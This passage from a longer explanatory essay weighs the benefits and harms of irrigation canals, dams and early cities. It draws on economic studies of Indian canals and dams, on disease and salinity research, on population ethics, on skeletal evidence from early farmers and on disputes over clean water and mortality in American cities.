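outcome = a + b × (1 if the village is below the canal, 0 if above) + c × (height relative to the canal) + other geography

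The term with c allows for anything that changes gradually with height, such as soil quality. The number b is the sudden jump at the canal, which measures the canal's effect. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

The design works only if nothing else changes suddenly at the canal's height. Rainfall, ruggedness and suitability for wheat and rice did not change suddenly there, but villages below canals were about 10% further from rivers, which the researchers adjusted for. Their main figures date from 2011 to 2013, about thirty years after the typical canal was completed, so they measure long-term outcomes rather than what happened in the first few years.

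| Outcome | Villages below the canal compared with those above |
| --- | --- |
| Share of farmland with irrigation | +7.5 percentage points |
| Crop growth in the dry winter season | +7.1% |
| Crop growth in the monsoon season | +1.7% (could be chance) |
| People per square kilometre | +15.4% |
| Consumption per head | +0.7% (plausible range −0.4% to +1.8%) |

Nobody records yields village by village, so the crop figures come from satellite measurements of how green the fields become. They leave little doubt that the canals increased harvests, mainly by making a second crop possible in winter. Yet people below the canals lived hardly any better, on average, than people above them.

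### Landowners and labourers

Most of the measurable gain went to landowners. Asher and colleagues estimated each household's consumption from its income and possessions. Landowners below a canal consumed about 2% more than landowners above it, and the difference was 2.9% among those with more than four hectares. The researchers found no significant gain for the roughly 70% of rural households that own little or no land.

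Their explanation is that people can move and land can't. When a canal makes a village's fields more productive, farmers want more workers and wages rise for a while. Labourers then arrive from elsewhere until the village pays no better than other places. In their model, the number of farm workers a village ends up with is:

workers = land × (θ × productivity / wage)^(1/(1 − θ))

θ is a number between 0 and 1 that says how strongly the harvest responds to extra labour. If θ is 0.5, a canal that makes the land 10% more productive brings in 21% more workers and raises the landowners' rents by 21%, while the wage ends up exactly where it started.

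Colonial records fit this account. Asher and colleagues cite a late nineteenth-century official who noted that wages were slightly higher in canal villages than in those that relied on wells. Labourers often came during droughts, and some stayed for good. By a rough calculation, the canals have added about 32 million people to India's canal villages and another 5 to 9 million to nearby towns.

Migration on this scale makes averages misleading. Suppose a village has 50 landowners who each consume 120 units and 50 labourers who each consume 80, so the average is 100. A canal raises each landowner's consumption by 2%, to 122.4, and 15 more labourers arrive and consume 80 each. The average falls to 98.4, although nobody in the village is worse off. If the newcomers consumed only 70 where they lived before, they have gained too.

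The comparison can also miss gains to labourers entirely. If canals had raised wages by 5% all over India, labourers above and below the canals would have gained equally, and the difference between them would still be zero. Asher and colleagues accept that they cannot measure benefits spread this widely, and think it plausible that wages also rose in the regions labourers left.

They did look for benefits that fade with distance, by comparing villages just above canals with similar villages at least 15 km away. In the introduction they report no such benefit to consumption, but in the results section they describe a significant one, shared equally by landed and landless households. So although landless people below a canal live about as well as those just above it, the canal may have helped both groups.

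### Canal towns

Researchers disagree more about towns. Asher and colleagues followed the populations of Indian towns back to 1901 and found that towns grew faster after canals reached the surrounding countryside. Blakeslee, Dar and colleagues (2023), in *Irrigation and the spatial pattern of local economic development in India*, found that irrigation made villages richer and more populous but shrank towns' populations and non-farm economies. In a 2021 version with the same title, they estimated that towns' population density fell by about 31%.

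The two findings may be compatible. Blakeslee and colleagues compared towns just inside an irrigated area with towns just outside it, while Asher and colleagues counted a town as affected if canals irrigated land within 20 km. Suppose canals helped a town inside the irrigated area grow from 10,000 people to 11,000 and one just outside grow from 10,000 to 13,000. Researchers using the first method would conclude that irrigation held the inside town back, while those using the second would conclude that canals made towns grow. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the possibility is a reason not to conclude from either study alone that irrigation was good or bad for Indian towns.

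### Women's work

Consumption figures leave out how people spend their days. Bozzi, Cai and Asher (2026), in *Income Growth and Women’s Work*, used the same comparison of villages above and below canals to study the main activity of adults aged 20 to 64. These are the differences in villages below a canal, in percentage points:

| | Women | Men |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the labour force | −1.7 (from 30.5%) | −0.5 (from 86.7%) |
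| Farm work | −1.7 | −1.5 |
| Paid work outside farming | 0.0 | +1.0 |
| Household work | +1.0 | 0.0 |
| Studying | +0.2 | +0.3 |

Women and men left farming at about the same rate, but men tended to move into paid jobs and women into housework. The two changes of 1.0 are the least certain figures in the table. Schooling rose by 0.07 years for women and 0.18 years for men, so the gap between them widened. The effects were larger in landowning families, which had also gained the most from the canals.

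Official statistics count unpaid work on the family's field as employment but leave out cooking and childcare at home. Most of the shift out of farming was away from families' own plots, where work is usually unpaid. Many of these women therefore probably exchanged unpaid farm work for unpaid work at home, and they may have worked just as many hours.

People can accept all these figures and still disagree about whether the women gained. Field work is exhausting, and children may get more care when women do less of it, but a woman who spends her days at home may meet fewer people and have less say over her own life. Bozzi and colleagues call the effect on welfare ambiguous. They had no data on women's working hours, well-being or autonomy.

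Better data would narrow the disagreement. If surveys showed that women below the canals worked two hours less a day and felt no more isolated, some critics would probably change their minds. Others wouldn't, because they think economic independence matters even to a woman who is content without it. The claim that canals reduced women's opportunities mixes fact and value judgment, since someone has to decide which opportunities matter before counting them.

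Without the canal, most of the women who left farming would have been working unpaid on the family's land. Bozzi and colleagues cite research suggesting that tens of millions of Indian women want work but can't find a suitable job, so housework is probably not everyone's first choice. The shortage of suitable jobs is a good reason to criticise employers and social norms in rural India, but a weaker reason to criticise the canals, which had no measurable effect on women's paid work outside farming.

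### When a milestone changes how many people there are

The 32 million people in canal villages raise a different problem if some of them would never have existed without the canals. Asher and colleagues assumed in their calculation that all 32 million had moved from elsewhere. The evidence roughly supports this, because canal villages don't have a larger share of young children or of people over 70, and Bozzi and colleagues found no detectable effect on fertility. If nearly everyone moved, we can compare each person's life in the canal village with the life they would have had elsewhere.

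Over longer periods, irrigation almost certainly led to more births and fewer early deaths. In *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (2011), Quamrul Ashraf and Oded Galor compared societies up to 1500 and found that more productive land led to denser populations but had no significant effect on income per head. If early irrigation worked the same way, most of the extra food fed extra people, who lived about as well as their ancestors.

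Whether that is an improvement depends on how we value extra lives. Suppose an irrigation system turns a population of 100 people at welfare 10 into one of 150 people at welfare 9, where 0 is a life just barely worth living. Philosophers have proposed several ways to compare the two:

| View | How it scores a population | 100 people at 10 | 150 people at 9 | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
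| Average | average welfare | 10 | 9 | loss |
| Total | number × average | 1,000 | 1,350 | gain |
| Critical level of 8 | number × (average − 8) | 200 | 150 | loss |

On the critical-level view, an extra life makes the world better only if its welfare is above some fixed level. If that level is 7, the two populations tie at 300. The irrigation system is a gain if the level is lower and a loss if it is higher.

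The main problem with the total view is what Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). However good the lives in a small population are, the total view ranks a large enough population with barely tolerable lives as better. For example, it ranks 10,001 people at welfare 0.1, a total of 1,000.1, above 100 people at welfare 10, a total of 1,000.

The average view avoids this but has other odd results. The average would also be 9 if the original 100 people stayed at 10 and the 50 newcomers were at 7. Nobody would have lost anything, and the newcomers would have lives well worth living, yet the change would still be a loss on the average view. The view also implies that if everyone alive were in agony at −10, adding people in slightly milder agony at −9 would make things better.

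With a critical level of 8, adding those 50 people at 7 lowers the score by 50, while adding three people who suffer terribly, at −7, lowers it by only 45. The view therefore ranks creating three miserable lives above creating fifty good ones. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius named this result the sadistic conclusion. Lowering the critical level makes such cases rarer but brings the view closer to the total view and the repugnant conclusion.

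Ancient irrigation was a large enough change to alter who met whom and when they had children. After a few centuries, probably nobody alive would have existed without it. Asking only whether the people who would have existed anyway became better or worse off therefore fails for ancient irrigation, though this simpler approach is sensible for a canal that opened ten years ago.

The evidence from India is easier to judge than the invented example, because consumption per head did not fall. Even if all 32 million people were extra lives, they would be a gain on the total view as long as their lives were worth living, and would make little difference on the average view. A critical-level theorist would have to decide whether a landless labourer's life in Bihar or Punjab is above the critical level. Consumption data can't settle that, and people who have never lived such a life may judge it badly.

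### Dams and the people who live near them

Many canals get their water from a dam, and the people near the dam may lose land so that others can farm theirs. India has more than 4,000 large dams. In 1948 Jawaharlal Nehru, the country's first prime minister, told people displaced by one of them that "you should suffer in the interest of the country".

In *Dams* (2007), Esther Duflo and Rohini Pande estimated who gained and who lost from irrigation dams. Engineers prefer to build them where a river slopes gently, since a flat river makes a poor reservoir site and a steep one erodes the canals. Duflo and Pande used river slopes to predict which districts would get dams as each state built more of them. They then studied how farming and poverty changed in those districts and in the ones downstream.

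Each dam raised farm production downstream by about 0.34% and made harvests there less dependent on rain. In the dam's own district, production did not rise significantly and dry years did more damage than before, perhaps because officials restrict water use upstream so that the reservoir fills. Each dam raised the rural poverty rate in its own district by 0.77 percentage points and lowered it by 0.15 points in each district downstream. A dam has 1.75 downstream districts on average, so the reductions total about 0.26 points, about a third of the increase.

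The poverty estimate is fragile. Duflo and Pande had figures for only five years, and when they allowed for different trends in districts suited to dams, the increase shrank to 0.25 points, with a margin of error several times larger. They wrote in a 2005 version of the paper that dams had "in aggregate, increased poverty", but the published abstract omits that phrase.

Palmer-Jones (2022), in *What should we say of Dams who mainly 'metrics' mastered?*, criticized Duflo and Pande's study more broadly. He could not reproduce most of their tables and argued that their data on river slopes contained errors. Using the storage capacity of dams and the actual paths of rivers, he found benefits downstream, where the land suited irrigation, and no clear harm to farming in the dams' own districts. The two studies' findings on farming differ less than he suggests, since Duflo and Pande didn't find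 a significant fall in production in those districts either. But he gives good reasons to doubt their method, and their poverty result, which he did not retest, depends on the same method.

There is less doubt that dams displaced people. Duflo and Pande report estimates of 16 to 40 million in India. Official figures for 34 dams show that 47% of those who had to move were members of the scheduled tribes, historically disadvantaged groups that make up 8% of India's population.

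In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed counting a change as an improvement if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. A dam whose extra harvests were worth more than the flooded land would pass this test even if the displaced families got nothing. Many families displaced by real dams did get nothing, because the authorities often ignored people who had no land or no formal title to it. Farmers downstream paid so little for their water that the charges often didn't cover the cost of running the canals.

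The test also treats a rupee as equally valuable to everyone. If a farmer who consumes 200 rupees gains 10 and a displaced labourer who consumes 50 loses 5, the two together have 5 rupees more. But the farmer is 5% better off and the labourer is 10% worse off, and most people would think the labourer's loss matters more than the farmer's gain.

Local politics also affected how much the losers suffered. Duflo and Pande found that dams increased poverty only half as much in districts where colonial rulers had not put landlords in charge of collecting taxes. They suggest that people there found it easier to organise and demand compensation.

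### Disease near the water

Reservoirs and canals also provide habitat for the freshwater snails that carry schistosomiasis worms. The disease can damage the bladder, bowel and liver. *Schistosomiasis and water resources development* (Steinmann et al., 2006) combined the results of 24 African studies. People who lived next to a reservoir were about 2.4 times as likely as others to have the urinary form of the disease and 2.6 times as likely to have the intestinal form. The effects of irrigation schemes were much less consistent. On average, they made almost no difference to the urinary form, but the risk of the intestinal form was nearly five times as high.

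Malaria can rise too, because mosquitoes breed in standing water. Ghebreyesus and colleagues (1999), in *Incidence of malaria among children living near dams in northern Ethiopia*, compared villages within 3 km of small dams with villages 8 to 10 km away, beyond the mosquitoes' usual range. Children near the dams caught malaria about seven times as often.

Duflo and Pande, by contrast, found no effect of dams on malaria in India, possibly because they had figures only for whole districts, which average about 8,000 square kilometres. A circle with a radius of 3 km covers about 28 square kilometres, or 0.35% of such a district. A reservoir with a long shoreline would affect a larger area, but it could still make malaria much worse in the nearest villages without noticeably changing the district's average.

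More mosquitoes don't always mean more malaria. Ijumba and Lindsay (2001), in *Impact of irrigation on malaria in Africa*, described a "paddies paradox". In many African areas where malaria was already common, villages with irrigated rice had more mosquitoes than their neighbours but no more malaria, and sometimes less. They suggested that farmers with more money could buy bed nets and medicine, and that the mosquitoes in rice fields may bite people less often. If the first explanation is right, part of irrigation's effect on health comes from the income it brings, and landless families near the same paddies may be exposed to the mosquitoes without having the money for bed nets.

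### Salt and the decline of Mesopotamian farming

All irrigation water contains a little salt. When the water evaporates or plants take it up, the salt stays in the soil. Irrigation can also raise the water table until salty groundwater reaches the roots. Farmers can wash the salt out with extra water, but only if the land drains well enough to carry the salty water away. Duflo and Pande cite an Indian government estimate that by 1991 about a tenth of the land irrigated by dams was waterlogged or damaged by salt.

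The most famous case is southern Mesopotamia, in what is now Iraq. *Salt and Silt in Ancient Mesopotamian Agriculture* (1958), by Thorkild Jacobsen and Robert Adams, argued that salt helped to ruin farming there. Wheat tolerates salt less well than barley, and the paper reported that wheat fell from about half the cereal crop around 3500 BC to almost nothing by 1700 BC. It also estimated from temple records that barley yields dropped from about 2,500 litres per hectare around 2400 BC to about 900 around 1700 BC.

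Marvin Powell disputed this in *Salt, Seed, and Yields in Sumerian Agriculture* (1985). He questioned how they had read the ancient records of seed and harvests, and argued that Sumerian farmers knew how to control salt. In 1988 Michal Artzy and Daniel Hillel defended the theory, arguing in part that washing salt out of such flat, badly drained land would have raised the water table and eventually worsened the problem. Their point makes long-term salt damage likely, but it doesn't show how fast the damage happened or how much of the region's decline it explains. Farmers can also switch from wheat to barley for reasons other than salt.

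If Jacobsen and Adams were right about the yields, salt took away much of the benefit of irrigation, as resistance does with antibiotics. But even 900 litres per hectare was far more than the fields would have produced without canals, because southern Mesopotamia gets too little rain to grow grain reliably.

Irrigation had allowed Mesopotamia's population to grow larger than the land could feed by other means. A family that went hungry around 1700 BC because its fields had turned salty could not go back to living as people had before the canals, since too many people now lived there. Anyone who judges Mesopotamian irrigation has to weigh the hunger of late generations against centuries of earlier harvests, and decide whether it counts in irrigation's favour that so many of these people lived at all.

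### Irrigation and autocracy

Irrigation may also have affected how people were governed. In *Oriental Despotism* (1957), the historian Karl Wittfogel argued that large irrigation works needed strong central direction, and that rulers who controlled the water could dominate everyone who depended on it. Historians and anthropologists rejected much of his theory, partly because several regions had states long before they had large-scale irrigation.

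Bentzen, Kaarsen and Wingender, in *Irrigation and Autocracy* (2017), tested a narrower claim, that countries whose farming historically depended on irrigation are less democratic today. They could not simply compare countries by how much land they irrigate, because autocratic governments may be better at forcing people to dig canals. So they used irrigation potential, which depends only on climate and geography. An earlier version, Bentzen, Kaarsen and Wingender (2012), defines it as:

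irrigation potential = (farmland where irrigation would more than double yields) / (all farmland)

Egypt scores 1 for irrigation potential and the United Kingdom scores 0. The researchers compared these scores with a democracy index that runs from −10 to +10. In the 2017 version, a country with full irrigation potential scores about six points lower on the index than a country with none.

"Irrigation and Autocracy" argues that in dry regions a few families could take control of the water, and with it the best land, and that these families later had both the motive and the power to resist democracy. It doesn't claim that digging a canal today makes a country less free. Consistent with its explanation, land ownership is more unequal where farming depends on irrigation. The link between irrigation and autocracy is weaker in former colonies, where Europeans had often replaced the older institutions.

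Deserts differ from wetter places in many ways besides irrigation, but the link remained after Bentzen and colleagues adjusted for rainfall, temperature, oil production and income. A harder problem is that neighbouring countries resemble one another. Much of the Middle East is dry and autocratic, and if its governments share some other historical cause, the analysis may count one coincidence as a dozen separate pieces of evidence. In *Understanding Persistence* (2020), Morgan Kelly tested 25 studies that trace modern outcomes to the distant past. After basic checks for geographical patterns of this kind, the effects typically shrank by more than half. Conley and Kelly repeat the warning in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2024) and propose a new statistical method to deal with the problem. Bentzen and colleagues partly address it by comparing regions within the same country, where they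 found similar results.

The explanation is also open to doubt. Landowners have not always opposed democracy. *Landowners and Democracy* cites Britain, which became a democracy with the eventual support of a powerful landowning class, and landed elites in Colombia, Pakistan, Thailand and Venezuela that have backed moves towards it. Villagers have also run some irrigation systems without a landlord or a despot, although Bentzen and colleagues think such arrangements tend not to last.

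Even if the link and the explanation are both correct, this comparison can't show what irrigation did to a particular country, because it compares places that needed irrigation with places that had enough rain. Egypt without irrigation would have been mostly desert, not a rainy country of small independent farmers like Denmark. It would have had far fewer people, and we have little idea how they would have governed themselves.

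## Cities: judging a change that left few records

Irrigated fields fed some of the first cities. By about 3100 BC, Uruk in southern Mesopotamia had tens of thousands of inhabitants, large temples and some of the earliest known writing. Most of the surviving tablets are accounts of goods such as barley, beer and livestock. Uruk's clerks recorded rations but left no figures on how many children died or how long people lived.

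Even with such figures, Uruk would be harder to judge than a drug. A patient either gets streptomycin or doesn't, but trade, writing, monuments, crowding, disease and powerful rulers all came with city-building, over centuries. If people in Uruk died younger than villagers, crowding might have been the cause, or many of them might have already been poor and ill when they arrived. The villages are also a poor guide to life without cities, because cities took grain and workers from them.

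### What skeletons can show

The best evidence about health in the earliest towns comes from bones and teeth. Archaeologists can estimate adults' height from their long bones, and short adults may have been hungry or ill as children. They also look for grooves in the tooth enamel, which form when illness, hunger or weaning interrupts a child's growth. Enamel doesn't repair itself, so the grooves remain in adulthood. Infections can leave a layer of new bone on the shins, and anaemia and some other conditions can leave porous patches in the skull and eye sockets.

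In a 1987 article, "The Worst Mistake in the History of the Human Race", Jared Diamond used such evidence to argue that taking up farming was a catastrophe from which people have never recovered. According to Diamond, the average height of men in Greece and Turkey fell from about 175 cm at the end of the last ice age to about 160 cm by 3000 BC. At Dickson Mounds in Illinois, people who took up intensive maize farming had almost 50% more enamel defects than the foragers before them and three times as many bone lesions. Diamond's claim also bears on cities, because they depended on farming.

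A fall in height need not mean worse health. Farming reached much of Europe with migrants from Anatolia, and if these people were genetically shorter than the local foragers, average height would have fallen even if everyone ate equally well. Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022), in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, tried to separate the two explanations by using bones and DNA from the same 167 prehistoric Europeans. They gave each person a genetic score for height, based on variants that go with being taller or shorter in modern Europeans, and then calculated:

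gap = height estimated from the bones − height predicted from sex and genetic score

| Period | People | Average gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before farming | 23 | +1.96 cm |
| Neolithic (early farming) | 46 | −1.87 cm |
| Copper, Bronze and Iron Ages | 98 | +0.34 cm |

After adjusting for genetic scores for height, early farmers were 3.82 cm shorter than the foragers before them. If there were no real difference, chance would produce one this large about 4% of the time.

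However, the genetic score explained only about 8% of the variation in height, so inherited differences between foragers and farmers could still explain part of the gap. When Marciniak and colleagues also adjusted for general ancestry, the shortfall shrank to 2.82 cm, and a difference of that size would occur by chance about 12% of the time. They think this adjustment partly counts the same genes twice. In an earlier study of more than a thousand skeletons, Samantha Cox and colleagues found similar heights just before and just after farming began in Europe, although most of the DNA came from different people than the bones.

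Other research makes it more likely that early farmers' growth really suffered. Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016), in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, examined 407 adult skeletons from Central and Southeast Europe and found impaired growth among the first farmers. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* (2021) reports that most studies since the 1980s have found that height fell with farming, though a few found no change or a small rise. It lists a greater risk of famine, a narrower diet and more infections in permanent settlements as likely causes.

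Smaller bodies may also have gone with larger families. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* (2023) suggests that early Mediterranean farmers had children closer together, which left less energy for growth. As with irrigation, how good or bad that was depends partly on whether extra lives count as a gain.

Diamond's claim that people never recovered fits this evidence less well. In the DNA study, height relative to genetic expectation rose in each period after the Neolithic. By the Iron Age it was 3.27 cm higher, although only seven skeletons were that recent. Macintosh and colleagues say the recovery took 6,000 years, or around 240 generations, so nearly everyone who lived during the bad period died before it ended.

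### A crowded town 9,000 years ago

*Bioarchaeology of Neolithic Çatalhöyük Reveals Fundamental Transitions in Health, Mobility, and Lifestyle* (Larsen, Knüsel and colleagues, 2019) examines the remains of over 700 people from Çatalhöyük, an early farming settlement in what is now Turkey. People lived there from about 7100 to 5950 BC. At its peak, 3,500 to 8,000 people were packed into mud-brick houses close to animal pens, rubbish heaps and latrines. The floors looked clean, but under the microscope researchers found human and animal faeces in the buildings. Soil samples also contained parasite eggs.

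Some of the skeletons suggest hard lives. Nearly everyone had enamel defects in their canine teeth. Of 93 skulls, 25 had healed fractures, apparently from hard, round objects such as the clay balls found at the site, and 12 of these people had been hit more than once. The thigh bones of adults and children became stronger from front to back over time, a sign that people were walking further, probably to graze their sheep.

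But the residents grew fairly normally. Adults were as tall as other Neolithic people, and children's early growth matched that of well-nourished modern populations. The researchers found no sign of tuberculosis or leprosy, which spread more easily in crowded places.

The enamel defects look less alarming when we measure their severity. *3D enamel profilometry reveals faster growth but similar stress severity* (2021) compared the depth of the grooves, allowing for normal variation in the tooth surface. The defects at Çatalhöyük were significantly milder than those in its samples of ice-age foragers and medieval people. Judged by severity, the town therefore looks fairly healthy, even though it looks about as unhealthy as possible when we count how many people had a defect.

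The lesions on the shins are also difficult to interpret. They became less common over the town's history, from 33% of people in the early period to 26% in the middle period and 19% in the late period. Less crowding could explain the second fall, because the town shrank after the middle period, but not the first, when the population was growing fast. Larsen and colleagues suggest, perhaps rightly, that animal pens and rubbish already exposed the early residents to infection. But the same conditions existed in the middle period, so they don't explain why lesions became rarer.

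The study mostly compares Çatalhöyük with itself at different dates, so it can't show whether the residents would have been healthier as foragers. It supports Diamond's claims about infection and hard work better than his claim about stunted growth.

### The osteological paradox

Even a clear fall in lesions might not mean that people became healthier. James Wood and colleagues explained why in "The Osteological Paradox" (1992), which researchers have cited more than 2,500 times.

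Their main point is that bone reacts slowly. Someone who dies of an infection within two weeks leaves a skeleton with no sign of it, while someone who lives with the infection for a year may develop a lesion. Imagine three villages of 100 people, all of whom end up in the village cemetery:

| Village | Catch the infection | Die within weeks | Survive and develop lesions | Skeletons with lesions |
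| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Isolated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Well fed | 100 | 20 | 80 | 80% |
| Poorly fed | 100 | 80 | 20 | 20% |

Four times as many people died quickly in the poorly fed village as in the well-fed one. Yet an archaeologist who took lesions as a sign of bad health would conclude that the well-fed village was the worst place to live. The poorly fed village's cemetery looks more like that of the isolated village, where nobody caught the infection.

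Children who die at a given age also tend to be frailer than those who survive it. Suppose 10 of a town's 100 five-year-olds have porous patches in their eye sockets. These children are frail, and 5 of them die that year, along with 5 of the other 90. Half the five-year-olds in the cemetery have the patches, but only a tenth of those in the town did. Wood and colleagues called this selective mortality. We could easily correct for it if we knew how much frailer the affected children were, but usually we don't.

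The average age at death also depends on whether births are rising or falling. Suppose half of all children die at age 1 and everyone else dies at 60, so life expectancy is 30.5 years. A town with 100 births every year buries 50 infants and 50 old people a year, and their average age at death is also 30.5. If births have instead doubled over the past 60 years, to 200 a year, the town buries 100 infants but still only 50 old people, and the average falls to about 21, although nobody's chance of surviving has changed.

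This matters for Diamond's argument because he also reported that life expectancy at Dickson Mounds, estimated from the skeletons' ages at death, fell from 26 years to 19 when farming intensified. If farmers had more children, which seems likely, extra births could explain some or all of the apparent fall. The tripling of bone lesions could mean that infections became more common, that more people survived them, or both.

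Height is less vulnerable, but it can still mislead. If undernourished children usually died among foragers but more often lived to be short adults among farmers, the farmers would look worse off because more of their undernourished children survived.

None of this shows that early farmers were healthy, since the same bones are compatible with opposite histories. In *From Optimism to Opportunity*, McFadden, Anderson and colleagues (2026) compare this to what philosophers of science call underdetermination, in which the evidence is not enough to decide between incompatible theories. They complain that many researchers mention the paradox as a limitation and then interpret lesions in the traditional way, and that some bring it up only when their results surprise them.

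When archaeologists know how old people were when they died, they can check whether those with a given bone lesion died younger. In medieval London, people with active lesions tended to die earlier than others, while those with healed lesions tended to live longer. Among Ancestral Puebloans in North America, people with enamel defects had a higher risk of death. But among children in medieval Ireland, those with more skeletal signs of stress had survived longer. Whether a lesion is a sign of frailty or resilience can therefore vary from place to place.

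McFadden and colleagues also recommend agent-based models, computer simulations in which imaginary people are born, fall ill and die according to rules the researcher chooses. The researcher knows how healthy the imaginary population was and can see what sort of cemetery it would leave. Several sets of rules may produce the same cemetery, so matching a real one doesn't prove that the rules were right. But simulations can show which histories are very unlikely, and how large a sample researchers would need to tell the others apart.

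The evidence probably supports the claim that many early farmers grew up in worse conditions than the foragers before them, which is more modest than Diamond's claim. To call farming a mistake, we would also need to know how many forager children died and how often foragers went hungry or killed one another. Skeletons provide some evidence on these questions, but the paradox makes much of it hard to interpret.

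### Death rates in nineteenth-century cities

Nineteenth-century cities left much better records. William Farr, who compiled statistics on deaths for the British government, calculated that life expectancy at birth in 1841 was 45 years in rural Surrey, 37 in London and 26 in Liverpool. Farr compared the number of deaths at each age with the number of living people of that age, which nobody can do with a cemetery. The reformer Edwin Chadwick instead used the average age at death, which his 1842 report put at 17 for labourers and their families in Manchester and 38 for those in rural Rutland. Chadwick was right that Manchester was deadlier, but his figures exaggerated the gap if Manchester had a larger share of young families, for the same reason that a growing town's cemetery makes the town look unhealthy.

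People kept moving to these cities anyway. Some presumably thought the higher wages were worth the risk, but others had lost their living on the land or didn't know how dangerous the cities were. We can't conclude from their choice alone that the cities made them better off.

In the United States the gap between city and country death rates had largely disappeared by 1940. Someone judging cities by health would have called them a disaster in 1850 but found little to complain of a century later. Whether cities deserve credit for the improvement depends on what caused it, and economists have disagreed sharply about one likely cause, clean water.

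In 2005 David Cutler and Grant Miller published a study of 13 large American cities between 1900 and 1936. During this period cities began to filter their drinking water through sand and to disinfect it with chlorine, but they did so in different years. This gave Cutler and Miller a natural experiment, since they could check whether deaths fell in each city when its own water improved. In simplified form, they estimated:

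log of death rate = city + year + city's own trend + (a × filtration) + (b × chlorination)

The first term allows for lasting differences between cities, and the second for anything that affected every city in a given year, such as an influenza epidemic. The third allows for deaths that were already falling steadily in a city. The numbers a and b measure how far deaths moved from this pattern once a city treated its water.

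Cutler and Miller concluded that clean water accounted for nearly half of the fall in the overall death rate and three-quarters of the fall in infant mortality.

Anderson, Charles and Rees (2022), in *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts*, also compared cities that improved their water at different times, but they covered 25 cities and continued to 1940. They included measures that Cutler and Miller left out, such as sewage treatment and limits on bacteria in milk. Filtration was associated with a fall of only 11 to 12% in infant mortality, and nothing else they studied appeared to have reduced deaths. If a city's infant mortality fell from 160 to 50 per 1,000 births, a 12% reduction would account for about a sixth of the decline, or 19 of the 110 deaths prevented per 1,000 births.

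Some of the disagreement came from copying errors. Anderson, Charles and Rees found that 79 of the earlier study's 410 counts of infant deaths were wrong, according to their research brief for the Cato Institute. Correcting these counts cut the estimated effect of filtration on infant mortality by two-thirds.

Cutler and Miller (2022) acknowledged mistakes and published new estimates. They agreed that the effect on infants was smaller than they had reported. But in the new estimates, filtration still explained 38% of the fall in the overall death rate in their cities, down from 43% in the original study. Anderson and colleagues published a reply in the same issue of the journal.

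The two teams now agree more about infants than about everyone else. The choice of cities may explain part of the remaining disagreement. Filtering water from a river full of another city's sewage should save more lives than filtering water from a clean lake, so the average effect depends on which cities are in the sample. The additional health measures are a less likely explanation, because Anderson and colleagues found that they had little effect.

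A rough check suggests that 38% is high but not impossible. In 1900 typhoid, the deadliest disease that Americans commonly caught from water, killed about 31 people per 100,000. Between 1900 and 1936 the overall death rate fell by about 560 per 100,000. Engineers at the time thought that for every typhoid death clean water prevented, it also prevented two or three deaths from other causes. If water treatment had prevented all the typhoid deaths and three others for each, it would explain about 22% of the fall. To explain 38%, it would have had to prevent about six others for each. But these are national figures, and typhoid was much worse in some of the cities Cutler and Miller studied.

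Infant diarrhoea is another reason for doubt. Deaths from it surged every summer at the start of the twentieth century, but the surge had mostly disappeared by 1930, according to NBER's *Public Health Efforts and the US Mortality Transition* (2021). Many historians credited cleaner water and milk. Anderson, Rees and Tianyi Wang tested this and found that water filtration apparently did not reduce these deaths in summer, when most of them happened, though it did during the rest of the year.

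If clean water did less than people thought, something else must account for the difference. Like McKeown, Anderson and colleagues suggest better nutrition and living conditions, but they call this an educated guess.

How many deaths clean water prevented is an objective question, since the answer doesn't depend on anyone's values. Everyone in the dispute also wants fewer infants to die. But the current answer to an objective question can still be wrong. For more than a decade, the best-known estimate for infants was far too high, partly because someone had copied numbers incorrectly. Other researchers found the error by checking the counts against published records, which nobody can do for Uruk.

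### Measures of scale

We have no figures on welfare in ancient cities, but archaeologists can measure other things, such as how large and complex the cities were. Several research projects have done so. None of them measures whether people were better off, and their creators mostly don't claim that they do.

The historian Ian Morris built a "social development" index to measure how well societies could get things done over the last 16,000 years. It gives up to 250 points each for energy use per person, the size of the largest city, the capacity to make war, and the technology for storing and sharing information. A score of 250 represents the highest level any society had reached by AD 2000. For city size, that was Tokyo with 26.7 million people, so each point stands for about 107,000 people. Rome had about a million inhabitants 2,000 years ago and scores a little over 9. That score would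 be the same whether Romans lived to 25 or 75 on average, though a healthier Rome might have grown larger. The index also counts a greater capacity to make war as social development, including the invention of nuclear weapons.

In a 2018 study, Peter Turchin and colleagues used Seshat, a database of past societies, to measure social complexity. They summarised information on 414 societies from 30 regions of the world as nine characteristics, including population, territory, levels of government, roads, writing and money. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the nine that best captures the differences between societies. This sum captured about three-quarters of the variation, which means that societies with large populations also tended to have more levels of government, more writing and so on.

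This is an interesting discovery about how societies develop, but the weights depend on how strongly the characteristics are correlated, not on how much each one matters to anyone. If every society with writing had also practised human sacrifice, the same method would have given sacrifice a positive weight.

Timothy Kohler and colleagues measured something closer to living conditions in a set of studies published in 2025. They compared the floor areas of more than 47,000 homes at over 1,100 archaeological sites to estimate how unequally people shared wealth. They expressed this inequality as a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all homes are the same size and approaches 1 if one home has nearly all the space. Large, lasting inequality typically appeared more than a thousand years after people began growing crops. It was greatest in the largest settlements of a region, and many places outside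 these regional networks of settlements stayed fairly equal long after they took up farming.

Many people care about inequality for its own sake, and it can affect health and freedom. But a Gini coefficient doesn't measure how well anyone lives. Compare two hamlets of four houses each:

| Hamlet | Floor areas (m²) | Gini coefficient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 0 |
| Unequal | 40, 40, 40, 280 | 0.45 |

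Every household in the unequal hamlet has at least twice as much space as any household in the equal one. If only floor space counts, the unequal hamlet is better for everyone. Someone could still prefer the equal hamlet if the owner of the big house had power over the neighbours, but we can't tell that from floor areas alone. A big house may also just have held more people.

These measures could still help us judge cities. If we learned that larger settlements usually had worse health, for example, the size of Uruk would be evidence about the lives of its people. But we would need separate evidence on health to establish that connection, which means returning to the skeletons.

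### Art, writing and monuments

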